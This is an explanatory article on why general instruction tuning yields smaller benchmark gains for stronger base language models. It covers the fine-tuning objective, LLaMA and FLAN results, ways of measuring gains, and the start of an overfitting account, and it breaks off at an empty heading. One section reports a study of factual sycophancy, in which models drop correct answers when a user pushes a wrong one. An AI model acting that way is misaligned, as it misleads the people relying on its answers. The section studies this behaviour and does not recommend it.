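# Why general instruction tuning helps stronger base models less, and whether overfitting explains it

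## Instruction tuning, base models and how a gain is measured

Instruction tuning is a stage in building AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using a huge collection of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The developer then instruction-tunes the base model by training it on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with a good response, after which it carries out requests instead of continuing them. Researchers measure the gain from instruction tuning by scoring the model before and after on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In several model families, weaker base models have gained more points than stronger ones, and researchers disagree about why.

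### What a base model does with a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Pretraining makes the model good at predicting likely continuations, but the likely continuation of a question is not always an answer.

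Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates instruction tuning with the request "What is the capital of France?" Before tuning, a model may treat this as the first line of a quiz and continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. An instruction-tuned model answers "Paris." The base model may well have learned the fact too, since it will usually complete the prompt "The capital of France is" correctly. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said that GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, continues a request as if the words came from a random web page.

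Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) on the mixture. The tuned model beat the untuned one on most of the kinds of task they had kept out of the training, so it had learned something more general than the training tasks. When they repeated the training without the instructions, the benefit on new tasks shrank substantially.

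How much more is debated. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that its training procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the procedure used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining.

### The training objective

Instruction tuning is the general-purpose form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training that raises the probability a model gives to example responses. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the example response. The quantity that training tries to lower, the loss, is

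$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *p* is the probability the model gives to each response token, given the prompt and the response so far. In words, the loss is the model's total surprise at the example response. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step adjusts the weights so as to bring the sum down.

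Pretraining applies the same formula to whole documents. In SFT the sum usually covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to write the user's side of the conversation. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained their models this way in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve open instruction datasets. They also used a chat template, a fixed layout with markers before each request and response.

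The formula rewards a model for assigning high probability to the exact tokens of the example, regardless of whether the response is true or useful. A model can do this by memorising the training responses, which means being able to reproduce them token by token. Whether memorisation harms the model's performance on other requests is a separate question.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lambert says the rate for SFT is usually a tenth to a hundredth of the rate for pretraining. Wang and colleagues used 2×10⁻⁵ for their smaller models. For the two largest sizes, they halved both the learning rate and the maximum length of an example, so comparing their small and large models does not isolate the effect of size.

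Wang and colleagues updated every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, then add their product to the original. It would then train only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full count, but this limits the kinds of change that tuning can make.

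An epoch is one full pass through the training dataset. Training loss is the average penalty per token on the examples the model trains on, and it is larger when the model gives the right token a lower probability. Validation loss is the same average over example responses held out of training. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three epochs of SFT in *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. Training loss fell from 0.42 per token at the end of the first epoch to 0.34 at the end of the third, which means that the typical probability on the right token rose from about 66% to 71%. Scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following benchmarks had levelled off within the first epoch, so the later passes fit the training examples more closely without measurably improving the scores.

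A model overfits when it fits the training examples in a way that makes it worse on new ones. "Worse" can mean a higher validation loss or poorer performance on tasks, and the two can disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. The models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs raised the ratings that people gave to their responses. Reports of overfitting therefore need to specify which of the two was measured.

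### Two ways to be a stronger base model

A stronger base model is one that scores higher before tuning. Developers can make a base model stronger by adding parameters, or by pretraining a model of the same size for longer or on better data. Both approaches produced similar gains in Meta's LLaMA models. Wang and colleagues tested the untuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 31.5%. The 13-billion-parameter version, pretrained on the same trillion tokens, scored 42.3%. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, pretrained on two trillion tokens, scored 41.8%.

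LLaMA-2 7B still had far more pretraining per parameter than LLaMA 13B, about 300 tokens against about 77. A bigger model might memorise a small dataset more easily, while tuning might more easily disrupt a smaller model with more pretraining per parameter, so there is no reason to assume that tuning affects them in the same way. Many comparisons also vary model size and the amount of pretraining together. The largest LLaMA models, for example, were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the smallest on one trillion.

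"Better data" for base models now sometimes includes instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then go through a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage, to which the developers added instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 base models as having instruction data in their pretraining, and Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as having none. If instruction tuning adds little to a base model already trained on instruction data, that earlier training may be the whole reason.

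### How much data counts as small

A small instruction dataset has between a thousand and tens of thousands of examples. Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand, has 15,011. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, is near the top of the range with 52,002. InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts also count as a small dataset.

Recent pipelines use far more examples. By Lambert's count, the Tülu 3 models of 2024 used about a million, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 in the main SFT stage of its R1 reasoning model. Chang and colleagues used 9 million. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model of only 4 billion parameters on about 14 million, roughly a thousand times the InstructGPT set.

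Counts of examples can mislead because examples differ in length. In the Rufus-Air data, mathematics and coding-agent tasks make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the tokens the model trains on. The number of epochs also varies. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a recent NVIDIA model, reports the best SFT performance after about one and a half epochs, compared with InstructGPT's sixteen. An older model may therefore have had both less data and more repetition, and a comparison across years cannot separate their effects.

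### The score before tuning

Measuring a gain requires a score from before tuning, and a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the request with no examples. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the request, which often lets a base model do a task without tuning, because after three questions with answers, the most likely continuation of a fourth question is an answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses three examples for its base models and none for the tuned ones, to separate a failure to follow the instruction from a failure at the task.

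The choice of baseline can change the measured gain considerably. When Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 of the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when they gave GPT-3 a well-chosen few-shot prompt, so a better prompt could provide some of the apparent benefit of the training.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection, that a base model's output is not a genuine attempt at a correct answer. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in that style is doing what pretraining rewards. On this view, a low score before tuning may be a poor measure of ability. Few-shot examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Some tests have no score before tuning. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*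 (2025) leaves those entries blank for base models because they lack a chat template.

### Two measures of improvement

Let *b* be a model's score before tuning and *a* its score after, both out of 100. The gain is *a* − *b*, in percentage points. The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the points the base model missed, (*a* − *b*) / (100 − *b*).

In a hypothetical example, tuning raises a weaker model's score from 30 to 45 out of 100 and a stronger model's from 80 to 86. The weaker model gains 15 of the 70 points it had been missing, which removes 21% of its errors. The stronger model gains only 6 points, but it had been missing just 20, so it loses 30% of its errors. Tuning therefore helped the weaker model more in points gained, but the stronger model more in the share of errors removed.

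A stronger model can gain less from instruction tuning without overfitting or any other fault in its training. If tuning removed exactly a quarter of every model's errors, a model that started at 30 out of 100 would gain 17.5 points and one that started at 80 would gain 5. A shrinking gain on its own is therefore weak evidence of harm. A drop in score after tuning is much better evidence, provided the drop is larger than the noise.

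Benchmark scores are often noisy. Wang and colleagues tested school mathematics on a sample of 200 questions, where a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues ran the same model twice on a 30-problem mathematics competition and got results 4.6 points apart. When the base model is strong, noise affects the share of errors removed more than it affects the gain, because the share is calculated by dividing by the base model's small error rate. This calculation also assumes that a score of 100 is reachable, which is false for any benchmark with mistakes in its answer key.

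### Instruction tuning and full post-training

A published base model and the same developer's "instruct" version are usually the wrong before-and-after pair for measuring the gain from instruction tuning, although they are the easiest to find. Post-training, everything a developer does after pretraining, now typically continues from SFT to preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT itself had a reinforcement-learning stage. The Olmo 3 Instruct models go through SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added a further stage in which the model learns from several specialised teacher models.

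These later stages can account for much of the final score. Chang and colleagues followed SFT with seven stages of reinforcement learning. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, their model scored 57.8 after SFT and 76.9 after the last stage. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its score rose from 68.2 to 75.6. Although their recipe is unusually open, we can't tell from it how much SFT itself helped, because they compared the SFT model with another developer's finished model rather than its own base model.

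A clean test needs the checkpoint saved immediately after SFT. Such checkpoints exist for a few model families. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, studies Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B partly because their developers published a checkpoint from every training stage.

General instruction tuning has added fewer points to stronger base models, and there are three possible explanations. Strong models may overfit small instruction datasets, fitting the particular examples at the expense of new requests. They may also have little left to learn from such data, because pretraining has already supplied most of what it teaches. The third possibility is forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites some of the base model's abilities, and a strong model has more of them to lose.

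## How the gain changes with the strength of the base model

The clearest evidence that stronger base models gain less comes from Wang and colleagues, who tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters on the same mixture of instruction data. The smallest model gained an average of 9.5 points across five benchmarks, and the largest gained 1.6. Other experiments only partly agree. In an earlier Google study, instruction tuning made small models worse at new tasks and large models better.

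### Four sizes of LLaMA

Wang and colleagues trained their Tülu models for two epochs on a mixture of seven datasets, four written by people and three with responses from OpenAI's models. By the sizes they list, the mixture held about 490,000 examples, so a small dataset does not explain why the gain shrank in these models.

Two of the five benchmarks, MMLU and Codex-Eval, used zero-shot prompts. Codex-Eval is a set of 164 Python programming problems, scored by the estimated chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. The other three benchmarks used few-shot prompts, which are fairer to a base model. GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, came with eight worked examples; BBH, a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks, with three; and TydiQA, which has questions in 11 languages about a passage that contains the answer, with one.

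| Base model | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TydiQA | Codex-Eval | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +13.3 | +15.0 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +8.6 | 26.7 | +9.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.3 | 33.6 | +9.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | +3.1 | +17.0 | +2.4 | −3.4 | +5.2 | 47.6 | +4.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | +0.5 | +9.0 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +2.5 | 54.1 | +1.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | +7.4 | +25.0 | +4.9 | +1.6 | +7.1 | 34.2 | +9.2 |
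| LLaMA-2 13B | +0.3 | +28.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 | +6.4 | 43.0 | +7.7 |

(The published table prints +7.4 for LLaMA-2 13B on Codex-Eval, but the two scores, 32.5 and 38.9, differ by 6.4.)

The average gain barely changes between 7B and 13B, then drops steeply. GSM, which tests school mathematics, accounts for much of this pattern. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain falls with each increase in model size, from 8.1 points at 7B to 5.2 at 13B, 1.8 at 30B and −0.2 at 65B.

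Some of these figures depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU question, the gains were 13.3, 5.5, 0.5 and −2.5 points, so the largest model went from a negligible gain to a loss. On BBH, the 65B model lost 3.7 points when it wrote out its reasoning but gained 2.2 when it answered directly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning does not enhance strong abilities the base model already has. They add that developers need to avoid making a model forget its original abilities. They don't attribute the shrinking gain to overfitting. They mention overfitting only when discussing a different result. Some of their larger models almost always refused to write anything toxic, and the researchers suspect that these models overfitted to examples of refusals.

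### The change in training settings

The halved learning rate for the 30B and 65B models could have shrunk their gains however strong the base models were. The limit on example length, halved to 1,024 tokens, also mattered. About a third of the mixture came from ShareGPT, a set of users' conversations with chatbots that average roughly 1,370 tokens, so the largest models would have missed the end of many of these conversations.

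The steep drop between 13B and 30B is therefore weak evidence on its own. But the MMLU gain had already halved between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, which were trained with the same settings. LLaMA-2 13B gained just 0.3 points on MMLU, and it should also have had the full learning rate and training length, since the exception Wang and colleagues describe covers only the 30B and 65B models. The change in settings may exaggerate the pattern on MMLU but can't have created it.

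### Share of errors removed

The stronger models had fewer points left to gain. Measuring each gain as the share of the model's errors that instruction tuning removed accounts for this. The shares for the four original LLaMA models were as follows.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19% | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| GSM | 17% | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| BBH | 8% | 7% | 5% | −9% |
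| TydiQA | 8% | 4% | −8% | 0% |
| Codex-Eval | 11% | 10% | 9% | 5% |

On MMLU the pattern survives the conversion. The 65B model had 41.3 points left to gain, against 68.5 for the 7B model. If tuning had removed the same share of errors from both, the 65B model would have gained about 8 points, and it gained half a point. BBH and Codex-Eval fall too, though more gently until the last step. (TydiQA gives partial credit for overlapping words, so its figures are shares of missing credit.)

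On GSM, by contrast, tuning removed about the same share of errors at 65B as at 7B, and a larger share at the sizes in between. The exact order of the four figures means little because the test used only 200 questions, but they are no evidence that a stronger base model learns less school mathematics from instruction data.

Changing how the gain is measured can reverse the trend. *FLEx* (2026) tests a prompting method that involves no tuning, and finds that accuracy gains look small for larger models, many of which already score between 80% and 95%. But the larger models often benefit most when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed.

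### Size and pretraining

Comparing LLaMA with LLaMA-2 helps separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining, because Meta kept the 7B and 13B sizes but trained them on twice as many tokens. LLaMA-2 7B starts about 7.5 points above LLaMA 7B on average, yet tuning improves it by 9.2 points, almost as much as the 9.5 points LLaMA 7B gains. On its face, this suggests that longer pretraining makes a model stronger without reducing its gain from tuning.

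That reading depends on GSM, where LLaMA-2 7B gained 25 points and LLaMA 7B gained 15. That 10-point difference is a little under two standard errors on a 200-question test. On the other four benchmarks, LLaMA-2 7B gained an average of 5.3 points, compared with 8.1 for LLaMA 7B.

LLaMA-2 7B and the original LLaMA 13B make a better comparison because they started at nearly the same average score, 34.2 and 33.6. LLaMA-2 7B reached it through longer pretraining and LLaMA 13B through size. Their gains were also nearly the same, at 9.2 and 9.3 points overall and 5.3 and 5.2 without GSM. The gains were close on individual benchmarks too, with 7.4 and 7.0 on MMLU and 25 and 26 on GSM. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that the score before tuning predicts the gain better than the number of parameters does. If large models gained less simply because they can memorise more of the training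 examples, LLaMA 13B should have gained less than LLaMA-2 7B.

The pattern does not hold for very weak base models. Wang and colleagues tuned two older models, OPT and Pythia, on the same mixture. Both are about the same size as LLaMA 7B, but Meta had pretrained OPT on 180 billion tokens and EleutherAI had pretrained Pythia on 300 billion, compared with one trillion for LLaMA 7B. Before tuning, both scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options.

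| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | GSM | Codex-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | +7.6 | +10.5 | +8.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | +9.0 | +12.5 | +7.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | +13.3 | +15.0 | +8.6 |

The weaker two gained less than LLaMA 7B on all three benchmarks, so on MMLU the gain first rises with the strength of the base model and then falls. *CLASS-IT* (2025) studies still weaker models, which are tiny and learn from about as much text as a child encounters. Its instruction-tuned models had seen more data than the models that were only pretrained, but did not consistently beat them. A model apparently needs some ability before instruction tuning can help it much.

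### Measures on which the gain does not shrink

Wang and colleagues also scored the coding problems on the first attempt alone. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 7.6, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.7 points, with no decline after 13B, while the best-of-ten gains fell from 8.6 to 2.5. A likely reason is that a strong base model can already solve many problems at least once in ten tries, so tuning helps it solve few new ones. Tuning can still make the model more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but a best-of-ten score mostly doesn't measure that improvement.

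Changes in safety-related behaviour did not shrink steadily with model size either. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, tuning raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 15 to 21 points at every size. On prompts designed to elicit hateful text, all four base models produced toxic output more than 80% of the time. Tuning cut this to 10.6% at 7B, 0.1% at 13B, 3.0% at 30B and 7.7% at 65B. Pretraining does little to make a model of any size refuse such prompts, so tuning can still change the behaviour of large models substantially.

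Wang and colleagues did not measure the gain on open-ended requests, the main thing people want instruction-tuned models for. They had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model, but left out the base models because they follow instructions so poorly. From smallest to largest, the tuned models won 48.6%, 56.5%, 62.3% and 61.8% of these comparisons. If untuned LLaMA would have done badly at every size, the gain on open-ended requests may well have grown with size, even though the gain on MMLU almost vanished.

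### FLAN and the opposite result

Two years before Tülu, Wei and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with their tuned model, FLAN. Tuning substantially improved the full model, which had 137 billion parameters, and a version with 68 billion, but it made versions with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse. The researchers trained every size for 30,000 steps on about 40 tasks, then tested it on three kinds of task missing from the training: commonsense reasoning, answering factual questions from memory, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

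Wei and colleagues suggested, but did not test, an explanation based on capacity, meaning how much a model can store in its weights. A small model may use all its capacity to learn the 40 training tasks, which leaves it worse at everything else. A large model can learn the same tasks and the general habit of following instructions, and still have enough capacity left to apply that habit to new tasks.

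Later experiments make it doubtful, at least as a rule about size. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used much the same method on models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Both improved on unseen tasks, despite being far smaller than the FLAN models that had benefited. The larger model improved on all 11 held-out datasets in the main comparison.

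Sanh and colleagues suggest two differences that might explain the disagreement. Their models had an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the request and another generates the response, and were trained to fill in missing words before being trained to continue text. Their prompts also varied more in length and creativity. Sanh and colleagues left the question of which difference mattered to future work. If either did, the model size at which tuning begins to help depends on the pretraining or the data, and 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

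Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, give more direct evidence against the capacity account. They tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. Scores on MMLU, which they excluded from training, kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks for every size except the smallest, including a model with only about a quarter of a billion parameters. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, hundreds of tasks should have overwhelmed the smaller T5 models.

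Their results on tasks included in the training fit the capacity account better. Scores on those tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then slipped as more were added, and the larger models peaked later and slipped less. Tasks do seem to compete for capacity in a small model, but this competition doesn't necessarily make the model worse at tasks not in the training.

The contrast between FLAN and Tülu also comes partly from what the researchers tested. Wei and colleagues excluded every dataset of a given type from training before testing on that type. Wang and colleagues wanted a good general assistant and applied no such rule, so they trained on worked reasoning and code and also tested both. A small model could improve on familiar kinds of task while getting worse on unfamiliar ones, and the two ways of testing would then show opposite effects of the same training.

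Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN's instruction tuning helped on some tasks but not others. The tuned model beat the base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which were phrased as finishing a sentence or paragraph. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning is not useful when a task already looks like text prediction. This conclusion fits the LLaMA results better than their capacity account does, because the gain disappears where the base model can already use what it learned in pretraining.

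### Flan-PaLM

Google later applied a larger version of the FLAN method to PaLM, a family of models with up to 540 billion parameters, using 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the tuned 540-billion-parameter model improved on its base by an average of 9.4%. A very large base model can therefore still gain a good deal from instruction tuning, although this figure alone doesn't show whether the smaller PaLM models gained more.

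Small models gained unevenly from instruction tuning. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compares tuned models with their bases on tests where the prompt contains examples whose labels are unrelated to their meaning, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. At 8 billion parameters, the tuned model beat its base by 28% at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and slightly outscored the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. At separating subjective from objective sentences, it did 23% worse than its base. Each score is based on 100 examples, so small differences mean little, but these two are large and in opposite directions. The average gain at 8B would therefore depend heavily on which tasks were included.

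### Released models up to a trillion parameters

More recent evidence covers much stronger models but is harder to interpret. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their released instruct versions. The smallest pair has 0.6 billion parameters and the largest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, has a trillion. On Math-500, a set of 500 advanced mathematics problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and used two automatic graders to mark the answers.

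| Pair, in order of size | Base score, standard grader | Gain, standard grader | Gain, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.0 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | 72.0 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

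Munjal and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves small models substantially, while the gains for large models are mixed and often marginal. The two 3B models and Kimi K2 fit that description. But size is a poor guide to strength in this group. Before tuning, Llama 3 70B scored well below Qwen3 0.6B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters. The table looks more like the Tülu pattern when sorted by base score, since the lowest-scoring model gained the most and the highest-scoring one gained almost nothing.

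The comparison again depends on whether gains are measured in points or as the share of errors removed. Under the standard grader, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 5.4 points but had only 10.2 left to gain, so its errors fell by 53%. Llama 3 3B gained 38.2 points, and its errors fell by 54%. Under Math-Verify, errors fell by 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 46% for Llama 3 3B.

Switching graders made an even larger difference for the Qwen models. Qwen3 14B lost 10.8 points after tuning under the standard grader, but 0.8 under Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that both graders made mistakes. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both graders rejected the answer "C" where the key had "(C)". Such mistakes can look like a loss of mathematical ability.

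The sampling methods also favoured the base models. For each problem, Munjal and colleagues took the base model's 20 most likely first tokens and let it continue from each, to get 20 different attempts. For the instruct models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and at 0.05 the samples would be nearly identical. The base models therefore had close to 20 real chances at each problem, while the instruct models had not many more than one. It isn't possible to tell from this comparison how much of the missing gain comes from the difference in sampling. Munjal and colleagues leave using the same sampling method for both to future work.

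Their results on GSM8K, the full version of the school mathematics test, raise a similar doubt. With eight worked examples in the prompt, all three instruct models from 70 billion parameters upward scored slightly below their base models, by 1.3 to 3.9 points. Without examples, every instruct model from 8 billion upward scored 27 to 33 points below its base model. DeepSeek-V3.1's instruct version solved only 69.9% of the problems without examples, yet it solved 95.2% of the harder ones in Math-500. A model that strong has probably not lost the ability to do school mathematics, so the output format or the scoring is a more plausible explanation. The instruct models had to return their answers in a fixed data format, while a separate small model extracted the answers from the base models' text.

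Results on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, don't follow the pattern. In the zero-shot test, the instruct version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 12.3 points below its base, while that of Qwen3 8B scored 4.8 points above. Among the larger pairs, three instruct models scored 9.9, 6.8 and 6.1 points below their bases, and one scored 2.8 above. The two 3B models, SmolLM and Llama 3, appear to have lost far more, but their published base scores are almost identical in every category. That is unlikely for two unrelated models, so those losses are best ignored. The one-shot scores for the Qwen3 0.6B base model also exactly match the zero-shot scores for the Qwen3 8B base model.

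Munjal and colleagues use released instruct models and do not try to separate the effect of SFT from that of the later stages. Their results are evidence about whether strong models gain from post-training as a whole, and only indirectly about instruction tuning.

### Resistance to social pressure

Tuning helps larger models more on one behaviour, which is keeping a correct answer when someone pushes a wrong one. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied this in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They compared 23 base models from six families, ranging from 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters, with tuned versions of the same size. "Tuned" again means the developer's whole post-training.

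Each test was a question with one right and one wrong option, and the researchers kept only facts that the model appeared to know. They measured the model's preference for the truth as

$$S = \log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

first with a neutral prompt, which gives S₀, and then with a prompt that endorses the wrong answer, which gives S₁. The model flips when S₀ is positive and S₁ is negative. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. Then S₀ is about 2.2, and any pressure that lowers S by more than that will flip it. A model can therefore resist pressure in two ways, by starting with a stronger preference for the truth or by moving less when someone pushes.

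De Marez and colleagues ranked models by how often they flipped under the kind of pressure that worked best on each. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. Among pairs above 7 billion parameters, the tuned models were significantly more robust (sign test, p = 0.006). Below that size there was no reliable difference. Tuning increased flips by a median of 42 percentage points in the small pairs it harmed and reduced them by a median of 9 points in those it improved.

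The change came mainly from the preference for the truth. Going from the smallest to the largest model in a family raised S₀ by a median of 2.9 among base models and 7.7 among tuned ones. Part of this difference arises because tuned models tend to give more extreme probabilities, but a clear advantage remained after De Marez and colleagues adjusted for that. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning increased the preference for the truth only modestly and also made the models easier to sway.

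This is consistent with the Tülu results on MMLU, because the two studies measured different abilities. MMLU tests knowledge of facts, and a stronger base model already knows more of them, so it has less to gain. The flip rate measures how often a model abandons a fact when a user insists on the opposite. It hardly improved with size in the untuned models, so even a strong base model had a lot to gain. But only two of the six families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, crossed once from harm to benefit, while the other four alternated between the two.

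### Where the pattern holds

Model families differ on other tasks too. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and tuned coding models problem by problem. In the DeepSeek-Coder family, the two versions became harder to tell apart as size increased, but in Qwen2.5-Coder they differed significantly on most benchmarks at almost every size. On a test of filling gaps in existing code, the base models did better in both families, even at larger sizes. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models about the US population, such as how diabetes rates vary with age. Tuning helped some models and hurt others, with little overall change in scores and no reported trend with size.

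Some of the large gains in small models may also be narrower than they look. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses a harder version of GSM8K that chains two problems, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. In the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, tuning raised the small models' scores much more on the original problems than on the chained ones. In the large models this gap was absent or reversed, although the developers had used similar or identical data and training. If small models learn more that is specific to a familiar benchmark, their scores on it exaggerate how much more they learn than large models. In these families, then, the narrow learning usually associated with overfitting appeared in the weaker models.

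The evidence that the gain shrinks as base models improve is strongest for LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on MMLU. There the gain shrinks whether it is measured in points or as the share of errors removed, and whether the base model is better because it is larger or because it was pretrained for longer. The evidence is weaker for mathematics. The largest LLaMA model gained fewer points on GSM than the others, but tuning removed as large a share of its errors as it did for the smallest, and the Math-500 results depend on the grader and the sampling. Below about 7 billion parameters, the trend often reverses, and the weakest models gain little or get worse. The gains in first-attempt coding, truthfulness and resistance to pressure do not decline steadily with size.

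## The view that strong models overfit small instruction datasets

On this view, a strong base model quickly learns the useful part of a small instruction dataset and then memorises the rest, which makes it worse on new requests. The best evidence comes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on school mathematics, where many passes over a small dataset hurt the stronger models far more than the weaker ones. But the same experiments suggest that a shorter run avoids most of this damage, and that strong models still gain less than weaker ones after a shorter run.

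### How overfitting could shrink the gain

The argument starts from what each training step does. At every position in a response, a model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Write *z*ₜ(*j*) for the score of token *j* at position *t*. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t(j)} = p_t(j) - \mathbf{1}[j = y_t]$$

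where the last term is 1 for the token in the example response and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score against this slope. It therefore raises the score of the example's token, with a push equal to the distance between that token's probability and 1, and lowers every alternative in proportion to the alternative's probability.

Suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?" and the example response is "The capital of France is Paris." A model might give "The" a 40% probability of being the first token and "Paris" 50%. Either can begin a correct response, but training on this example makes "The" more probable and "Paris" less. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, point out that repeated updates like this make the alternatives steadily less probable, including the valid ones.

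Early in training, much of the gradient comes from behaviour worth learning, such as answering a question instead of adding more questions. A capable model may learn this within the first pass through the data. Once it gives such a token a probability of 99%, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has a size of only 0.01. Most of the remaining gradient comes from tokens that the request does not determine, such as the writer's choice of opening words, where the response stops, or a typing mistake. The model can predict these only by memorising the example. After a few passes through a few thousand examples, a strong model may have memorised them and brought the training loss close to zero, but the weights it changed to do this also affect its responses to every other request.

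The last step is that a strong model has more ability to lose. The gain from tuning is the benefit of learning to follow requests minus the harm done by fitting quirks. In a hypothetical case, learning to follow requests might add 12 points to both a weak model and a strong one, while memorisation removes 2 points from the weak model and 9 from the strong one, so their gains would be 10 and 3. On the pure overfitting account, the benefit is similar for both models and the harm grows with strength. If strong models instead have little left to learn, the benefit is smaller. Forgetting also increases the harm, but it can begin with the first updates and does not require memorisation.

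### Model size and the speed of memorisation

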